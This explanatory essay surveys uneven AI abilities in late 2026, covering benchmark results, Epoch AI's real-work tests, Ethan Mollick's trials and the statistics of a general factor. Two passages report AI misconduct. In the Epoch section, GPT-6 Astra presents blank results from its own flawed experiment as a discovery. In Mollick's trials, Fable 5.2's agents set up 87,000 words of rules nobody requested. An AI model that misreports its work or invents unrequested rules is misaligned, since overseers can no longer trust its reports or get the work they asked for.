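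The models' lead in science comes partly from recall. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, experts in the relevant field score 81.2% and the best model scores 94.6%, but skilled generalists score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The index also relies heavily on estimates, since only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. In four of ten runs, the calculation put the best models below the average person on abstract puzzles.

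### Mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

The clearest strength of current AI systems is in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on its hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, gives the unrounded figure as 97.6%. Three years earlier, the Google DeepMind grid had rated language models little better than an unskilled person at mathematics.

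Abstract puzzles used to be the standard example of a gap in AI ability. Chollet designed the ARC tests around problems that a system could not have practised. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that three other teams also passed the 85% threshold, in results released on 4 December. Because these teams built their programs for the contest, their scores are stronger evidence that AI methods can solve such puzzles than that any one system has broad ability.

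GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, so its results on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, bear more directly on breadth. This test, launched in March 2026, puts a system in an interactive environment without explaining the rules or the goal. The system has to experiment to work out what counts as winning, and then win. On 3 September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with different supporting software. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November version of the model, scored 100% with such software.

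AI engineers call this supporting software a *harness*. It passes information to the model, manages what the model keeps from one step to the next and carries out the model's actions. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and the 99.9% came from a harness supplied by OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software with the higher score, which slightly overstates its role because a weak model would not score 99.9% with the same software. Still, the result shows that a model's measured ability to solve unfamiliar problems may differ greatly depending on the harness. Morris and colleagues recommend measuring jaggedness separately for a model alone and for a complete system with its tools, and a gap of 37 points on one test is a good reason to do so.

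ARC Prize also announced that Astra did better than people on 96% of the levels. The model kept track of unfamiliar environments by writing itself compact symbolic notes, which recorded details such as the position and length of each mechanism. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world like these. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but denied that success on ARC proved it was an AGI. He expected it to have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best in fields where a computer can check the answer.

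### Real work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. For one graphic, Epoch supplied many examples of its house style, but Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information to take in, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one.

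A failure in a pilot experiment is more worrying. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A junior researcher might make the original mistake, but most researchers would become suspicious if a fifth of their results were blank.

A score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing the staff, because models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. However, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step.

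Epoch published another round on 17 November 2026, which included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work would not reliably fix these problems.

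The test covers one organisation, and research is not typical office work. But its graders knew what a good result looked like and did not need to reduce it to something a program could score.

Different systems also have different gaps. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. In its results of 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a milder version of the same weakness in the model's predecessor. A company that chose the best model for each job would therefore get more even performance than any single model provides.

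### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, used Claude Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. By that definition, he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and calls it "Jagged AGI". He thinks its remaining gaps are now harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

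Mollick tried tasks outside coding and video because AI companies have concentrated on those two areas. For one task, Mollick asked the model to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, and knew of no public instructions for doing so. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to change the colours and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time.

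Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before launch, partly because he was concerned that the business would take customers' money without giving them enough in return. The trial is therefore good evidence of how well Fable 5.2 can plan a business, but it did not test whether Fable 5.2 could run one.

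The gaps were clearest in a literary project. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a notoriously demanding course at the University of Michigan, with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for a fun and engaging version. The model researched the surviving records, wrote about all 35 major works on the list and built a website. Mollick thinks this work would have taken people months, and he found no major errors when he checked it. Yet the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of the poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It could fix each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it did not identify any of them itself.

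Mollick isn't sure whether this shows poor taste or poor instructions. The Epoch chart suggests that instructions aren't the whole explanation, because the model in that case had many examples of what its client wanted and still missed the point.

In another trial, according to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on Mollick's tests, Fable 5.2 led a team of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Their quality varied and many repeated the same themes, so Mollick told it to stop making new ones and polish those it had. A few days later, he found that the agents had set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules. According to the same report, an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 agents worked on it for eight days, and the result starts up on a laptop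 and has windows, file storage and a login screen. Persistence and organisation helped there because the goal was clear, but the same qualities produced a rulebook when the instruction was to "polish", which has no obvious end point.

Mollick set the tasks for these trials and judged the results himself, without a comparison group. The trials are most useful as descriptions of how a very capable model fails, and on that they agree closely with Epoch's more systematic grading.

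### Acting in the physical world

Mollick's definition of AGI and the ten-ability score both exclude physical work, so neither can show how well AI would do outside a computer. Prunty and colleagues note that systems that otherwise seem very capable still struggle to perceive and act reliably in natural, visually complex surroundings. Reasoning about actions and objects was also the weakest part of their six profiles, though benchmark questions can test it only indirectly because the AI has no body to control.

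Using a computer falls between answering questions and physical work, because the model must navigate a screen and carry out long sequences of clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Have the gaps moved?

In 2024, the typical example of jaggedness, from Karpathy, was a model that could not compare 9.11 with 9.9. In late 2026, it is a model that can write a thorough course on European literature but doesn't detect that the course is dull. This change might suggest that the gaps have moved from simple errors to taste, judgment, memory and physical action.

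Saying that AI's weaknesses have "moved" is partly true but misleading. Memory and physical action are old weaknesses that stand out more now that others have shrunk. Weak judgment is probably old too, but nobody could test whether an AI knew when to stop a week-long project until AIs could work for that long. Simple errors also persist. Astra's pilot experiment failed because of a badly chosen setting, and Astra then showed poor judgment by mistaking the consequences for a discovery.

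The choice of tests also affects which gaps people see. Once models score close to 100% on problems with checkable answers, those tests can't reveal further gaps, and attention shifts to work that people must grade by hand. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the abilities AI systems need for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve. In a field with poor tests, a gap could close or widen without anyone being able to show it.

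The best way to tell whether a particular gap is closing is to repeat the same test on newer models, and two gaps appear to be narrowing. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that rewards planning ahead, to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. At Epoch, the best average score on work that needs judgment rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, which would be very fast progress if the two rounds are comparable.

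## Does one general ability underlie AI test scores?

A new model usually improves on many benchmarks at once. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a table showing the model ahead of its rivals on nineteen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this odd, because benchmarks on different subjects ought to measure different things.

If a single ability drives all these scores, a model's remaining gaps should shrink as that ability grows. But the scores would also rise together if developers were working on everything at once. In that case, a gap would close only if developers worked on it.

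### Spearman's general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman faced the same puzzle about people in 1904, when he observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists measure this with a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 if there is no such relationship, and negative if high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Spearman proposed that a *general factor*, or *g*, accounts for the positive correlations.

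In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute explains why the idea has lasted. A single dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Different sets of tests give almost the same g, and g helps predict how people do at school and work.

Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores would correlate even without a general ability if each test drew on many small skills and the tests shared some of them. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a real capacity that causes it. Researchers have repeatedly found the statistical pattern in AI systems, but establishing that a single capacity causes it is much harder.

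### How principal component analysis works

*Principal component analysis* is the usual way to look for such a pattern. Suppose a large group of models takes tests in mathematics, programming and law, and the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.7. The analyst first rescales each test's scores to have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the total variance is 3.

The analyst next looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the variance just by choosing bigger weights. In this example no test stands out from the others, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the weighted sum is:

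$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{\sqrt{3}}\right)=\frac{3+6\times 0.7}{3}=2.4$$

The 3 in the numerator comes from the tests' own variances, and the other term comes from the three correlations, each counted twice. This weighted sum is the *first principal component*, and it accounts for 2.4 of the total variance of 3, or 80%. Two smaller components account for the other 20% and describe how models differ apart from their overall level, such as being better at mathematics than at law. If the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for only a third of the variance.

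The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If k tests all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. A correlation of 0.7 gives 80% with three tests but 71% with 39, so a study of four or five benchmarks will report a higher figure than one that finds the same correlations among dozens.

Thomson's objection also applies in this example. Suppose the mathematics, programming and law tests each draw equally on ten unrelated skills. Mathematics shares five of its skills with programming and the other five with law, and programming and law share five more. No skill is used in all three tests, yet each pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and the first component accounts for two thirds of the variance. Test scores can therefore rise and fall together, and produce a large first component, without having a common cause.

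### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same regularity to put models on a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). A single benchmark isn't enough, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), because a bad model and a terrible one both score 0% on a hard test, and a good model and an excellent one both score 100% on an easy test. Models now improve so fast that each benchmark can distinguish between them for only a short time.

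Their solution comes from educational testing, where *item response theory* makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which controls how quickly scores rise as ability increases. An S-shaped curve then gives the expected score:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts that a model with an ability of 130 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 170 would score 88%.

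A computer estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together by finding the numbers that best reproduce the models' actual scores. Two models can be placed on the same scale without taking the same test, as long as other models link them. For example, if an old model took only an easy test and a new one took only a hard test, the scores of models that took both show how much harder the second test is.

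Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete in METR's tests. The best score has since reached 173, according to *Claude Opus 4.5*, Epoch AI's comparison of that model with 247 others. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores.

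The best score on the index has risen faster since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Small differences on the scale mean little. In the same analysis, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, each with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Epoch also recalculates every score when new results arrive, so a model's score can change after the model is released. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in the trend analysis, and its score is now 152.

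Ho and colleagues admit that a single number oversimplifies a model's abilities. A system that is excellent in one field and poor elsewhere gets a low score. The index also has the faults of its benchmarks, including the risk that developers train for particular tests.

### A general factor among lopsided models

The ECI measures models against each other, so a task is difficult on this scale if AI systems do badly on it, whether or not people do. One dimension could therefore describe the differences between models perfectly even if every model were extremely uneven by human standards. Suppose three models take two tests on which the average person scores 100.

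| Model | Mathematics | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 120 | 20 |
| Middle | 140 | 40 |
| Newest | 160 | 60 |

Scores on the mathematics and memory tests correlate perfectly across the three models, and the first principal component accounts for all of the variance. Yet each model is far above people at mathematics and far below them at memory, and the gap between the two scores is the same in all three, so each is a savant system in Schneider's sense. A general factor among AI models is therefore no evidence against jaggedness.

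It may still be evidence about how later models will score. If the scores in this example keep rising together, memory will reach the human average two models later, and the newest system will no longer have a gap. That forecast depends on why the scores rise together.

Adding people to the data makes a single scale much less convincing. For years, most people found abstract visual puzzles easy and could only guess at graduate-level science questions, while many models struggled with the puzzles and did well on the science. No single ranking can put people above models on the puzzles and below them on the science. The August 2026 index that included human groups therefore used four scales.

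### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs using *rank correlation*, which measures how closely the models' order on one test matches their order on another. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If abilities in these fields were independent, the second figure would be close to zero. Models' ranks on a coding test predict their ranks in another field almost as well as they predict their ranks on another coding test.

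Epoch also found that the ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks. This is weaker evidence, because Epoch calculates the ECI from those benchmarks.

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on all the benchmarks. Among the twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of the total weight, the weights range from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for the GPQA Diamond science questions. Epoch estimated the many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the general pattern look a little stronger than it is.

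A different set of tests gives a different figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a general factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks. The paper presents this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Epoch's data include tests of understanding video, playing games and operating a computer, and a general factor tends to account for less of the variance when the tests are more varied.

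### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch compared its components with those from random data and found only one other that might be more than noise, and it was borderline. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at visual tests and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because this combination fit Anthropic's Claude models. The five highest-scoring models all came from Anthropic, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

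A second method gave a similar result. Epoch calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the ECI. A model with an ECI of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that Claude models were consistently better at software engineering than their ECI would predict, and worse at mathematics. The weakness in mathematics seemed to be shrinking, since the mathematics indexes of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their ECI.

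Claude Fable 5, released in June, appears to have removed the weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Fable 5 scored 88%, ahead of about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

A rise in general ability would explain why Claude got better at mathematics, but not easily why it caught up with other models of the same overall level. More likely, Anthropic changed something that helped mathematics in particular, such as the training data. If so, the company's priorities caused both Claude's earlier weakness in mathematics and its later catching up.

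Such differences are still small compared with overall progress. Lee reports that when GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166, its mathematics index was 170 and its software index was 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower ECI of 164 but a higher software index of 167. The 6-point gap between Astra's two subject indexes equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. That would matter to a buyer choosing a model for programming, but it would barely be visible in a chart covering several years.

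### The evidence from 591 older models

Researchers had found a general factor before reasoning models existed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 language models in which the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share their work, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They then compared the models' scores on 12 tests.

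The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between human mental tests. Ilić and Gignac used *factor analysis*, a method related to principal component analysis that separates what tests have in common from what is specific to each. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

They suggest several reasons this is higher than the usual figure for people. Models do not get tired or lose concentration, so they can take very long tests, which contain less random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the 12 came from one collection of multiple-choice exams called MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. Three of the nine, covering ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test.

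Ilić and Gignac chose not to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because they were unsure whether it reflected intelligence or *achievement*, meaning knowledge and skill that a system has already acquired. A student who has memorised the textbook may get the same mark as one who can solve unfamiliar problems, and these tests could not reliably distinguish between the two. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the factor, with a correlation of 0.54, but a bigger network could be better at reasoning, at storing facts or at both.

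These were mostly small models, and the data are from March 2024. The study is good evidence that the general factor isn't limited to a few famous systems, but it can't show whether the factor is as strong among today's best models.

### Has the general factor weakened?

In April 2026 Krakauer argued that it has not been stable. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those scores. He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each group, using four of the five benchmarks.

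| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 the leading companies were all building bigger networks and training them on more text, but then they began to specialise. Some trained models to reason at length, and others concentrated on programming or tool use. The fall to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

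But the last group has only four models, too few for a significance test. For the other groups, Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component chance would produce. With seven models, one shuffle in twenty gave a share of at least 64%, and chance would produce such a share more often with only four. The 64% figure therefore can't show that those four models have a general factor, let alone that it is weaker than before.

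The earlier fall has better support. When all five benchmarks are included, the first component's share dropped from 92% among the seven models in the 2023–24 group to 77% among the seven models in the next group. Another test also found a change in early 2024, although Krakauer warns that this test can't fully separate a change in structure from general improvement over time.

Higher scores could also explain the lower correlations. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups. When most models score near the top of a test, the differences between them are small and depend more on chance, which lowers the correlations even if no model has specialised.

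Krakauer also reports the correlations between benchmarks after removing the first component. Seven of the ten become negative, and the average is −0.24. Most of this is a mathematical effect of removing the component, although Krakauer takes it as a sign that models gain at one kind of task at the expense of another. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average from its scores. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

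Scores on competition mathematics still correlate positively with scores on difficult science questions, and scores on school arithmetic still correlate positively with scores on short programming problems. AI models seem to have narrower abilities beneath the general one, as people do.

### Why the scores might rise together

The most obvious confound is time. If a school tested all its pupils, from age five to fifteen, in spelling and long jump, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Later AI models are likewise better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that this will produce high correlations between benchmarks that cover many years of models. METR's tests, for example, include models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

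Krakauer tried to remove the effect of progress over time by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance across the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, so progress over time inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it.

Comparing models by date doesn't remove differences in size. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day, and their ECI scores were 150, 146 and 141 in Epoch AI's trend analysis. Smaller models tend to do worse at everything. This might be because size increases one general ability, or because a bigger network has room to learn more separate skills.

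Training data could also make the scores correlate. Companies train their models on much of the same text from the internet, which covers law, chemistry and programming. A company that collects more of this text, or filters it better, will improve its model in all three subjects, even if knowing chemistry doesn't help with law.

Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they work to improve those scores. Nothing quite like this happens with human intelligence tests, because nobody redesigns the people taking them between tests. A company with enough money to work on every well-known benchmark would raise its scores on all of them together, producing positive correlations among them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, those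 models' scores would overstate their general ability.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and each needs its own work. Models still improve broadly because customers want many things and developers fund work on all of them.

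AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else. Early large language models looked more like the deep world. They learned only to predict text but beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so the general factor can't show which one we are in. Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Claude's later recovery in mathematics is also evidence for that world if Anthropic worked to bring it about. Epoch sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for individual industries, because they would have less reason to spend this way if improvement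 in one field reliably spread to the others. But the spending may be worthwhile even if much of the improvement does spread, so it doesn't prove that little does.

Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for, and checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. In a deep world, the models with the highest ECI should also do best on this benchmark. In a contingent world, the ECI should predict the scores poorly, because developers haven't worked on that ability yet. The test would work best with many models released within a few months of each other, so that general progress couldn't produce the correlation. The task would also have to be hard enough to separate the models, but not so hard that they all fail.

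Such a task is hard to find. Outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data, so they can't be sure what would be unusual for a model. If the ECI predicted the scores well, a sceptic could reply that the training data had included something similar. Epoch also suspects that a benchmark gets more attention when the best models do badly on it, which would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

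Epoch's tests on its own office work come fairly close to what it describes. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points apart despite having about the same ECI, so the index clearly misses something that matters in that work. But six models are too few to show how much it misses, and office work is an ordinary task for systems sold to offices. Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on others can show cause and effect more directly.

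How far the gaps will close depends on the answer. In a deep world, progress in mathematics and programming would also improve judgment, taste and other abilities that are hard to train directly. In a contingent world, Epoch doubts that there is a limit in principle to how many abilities could be added, but developers would have to pay for every improvement. AI could still become very broad, as long as investment kept growing. Gaps would most likely last in work that few customers pay for, or for which nobody can collect good training data.

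## Why training produces strengths and gaps

Whether progress in mathematics will also improve an AI's judgment depends on how training produces abilities. Researchers have proposed four main causes of uneven abilities: gaps in the training data, a training method suited to tasks a computer can score, the lack of a lasting memory, and skills that people never wrote down.

### What the training data leave out

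The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model only on this puzzle.

Bhatia first invented a language for the puzzle with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark a solved board. The first 16 symbols of a sentence describe the starting board, and each later symbol names the next tile to move. The training text consisted of a conventional algorithm's solutions to a million random boards. The model had the same basic design as the ones behind ChatGPT. It learned to predict the next symbol, which in this language means choosing the next move.

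The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards. On 2,996 of them it played exactly the same moves as the algorithm. Of the other four, it solved two by a different route and failed on two. It could not have done this by memorising answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the training text covered about 0.00001% of them.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move, and lost. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

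This is because random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Training did include nearly solved positions, because every solution passes through one just before it ends, but they came only after a long series of moves, never as the starting board. That difference wouldn't matter to someone who understood the aim of the puzzle.

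Commercial models train on far more varied text, so their gaps are rarely this clear-cut, but the data can still explain some sudden improvements. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. According to notes in jc-aiwiki's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* on a 2026 talk by Karpathy, this was because OpenAI had added chess data to pretraining. A user who didn't know about the added data might have attributed the improvement to better reasoning.

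Bhatia's model would presumably improve if its training text included some easy boards. The developers of a general-purpose model can likewise add examples for any gap they find, but people don't naturally think of testing a strong player on a solved puzzle.

### What a computer can score

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. Reinforcement learning lets it practise, and with practice it can surpass the people it learned from. In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that jaggedness arises mainly because some tasks suit this kind of practice better than others. A task is suitable if the model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and have them scored automatically. Mathematics problems and computer programs meet all three conditions. Creative and strategic work mostly doesn't, so a model has to learn it by imitation or by generalising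 from what it has learned elsewhere.

Karpathy compares today's AI with the computers of the 1980s. The jobs most at risk then were those, such as typing and bookkeeping, whose steps someone could write down as rules. Now the most exposed jobs are those whose results a computer can check.

If Karpathy is right, progress should have sped up most on checkable tasks once companies started using this training heavily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. When reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three of them: the ECI, METR's measure of task length, and an index of mathematics tests. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

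Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, didn't speed up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual problem, without any outside tools. A computer scores these attempts too, so verifiability alone can't explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on this sort of task. It also warns that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. Reasoning models also do more computing before they answer, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the acceleration on the other three measures.

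Karpathy's later addition to this explanation fits the WeirdML result. According to the notes on his 2026 talk, a model's strengths also depend on which tasks companies choose to work on, and companies build more practice environments where there is money to be made. A checkable task can therefore remain a weakness if nobody trains on it.

### No lasting memory

A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Anything it learns from a user lasts only while the text remains in its *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. For Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight programming model, the window holds 262,144 word fragments, or about two novels. A model's harness can save notes for later, as in the ARC-AGI-3 tests. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of pie charts, but it is much harder to write a note that improves someone's judgment about charts.

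Reinforcement learning may even contribute to the problem. Karpathy's first condition is that the model can start again after each attempt, and a model that always starts again gets no reward for remembering what happened last week.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, and in December 2025 Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, a post on One Useful Thing, still called memory "a weak spot with very little improvement". It is less clear how many other weaknesses come from this one. A new employee also makes charts in the wrong style, but gets better after a month of corrections. Some of what looks like poor judgment in AI may come from its failure to retain such corrections.

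### Skills nobody wrote down

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or do well on an intelligence test, but extremely hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that sight and movement are very complex but feel effortless because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine them. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard mainly because people are not very good at it.

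People can explain how they do long division but not how they recognise a face or keep their balance, so the last two skills are harder for a system to learn from text. Metz (2026) points out in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* that the internet records what people do in the digital world but holds comparatively little about the physical one. In Metz's example, a software engineer, Anuradha Weeraman, told several chatbots that his car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. Plenty of text recommends walking short distances, but hardly anyone needs to write that a car has to be at the garage for a mechanic to fix it.

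Much expert knowledge is also unwritten. Toner is married to a chemist who builds parts for his experiments, finds that they don't quite work, and tries again. Toner once saw a takeaway container taped to his lab equipment. An older colleague with decades of such tinkering could give useful advice over a video call, which some definitions would count as purely "cognitive" work. Toner doubts that an AI without any of that experience could advise well.

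The newest models still have trouble interpreting images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure that required consistent success on groups of closely related questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. In an informal test in July 2026, August (2026) found that leading models were also terrible at jigsaw puzzles.

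These results fit Moravec's observation better than the idea that the data are missing, since the internet is full of pictures. Extra reasoning probably helps so little partly because a model reasons mostly in words, which cannot recover a detail it missed in the image. Computers did eventually learn to recognise faces, decades after they learned to play draughts, so Moravec's paradox is not a permanent limit.

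### Does practice in one subject help in another?

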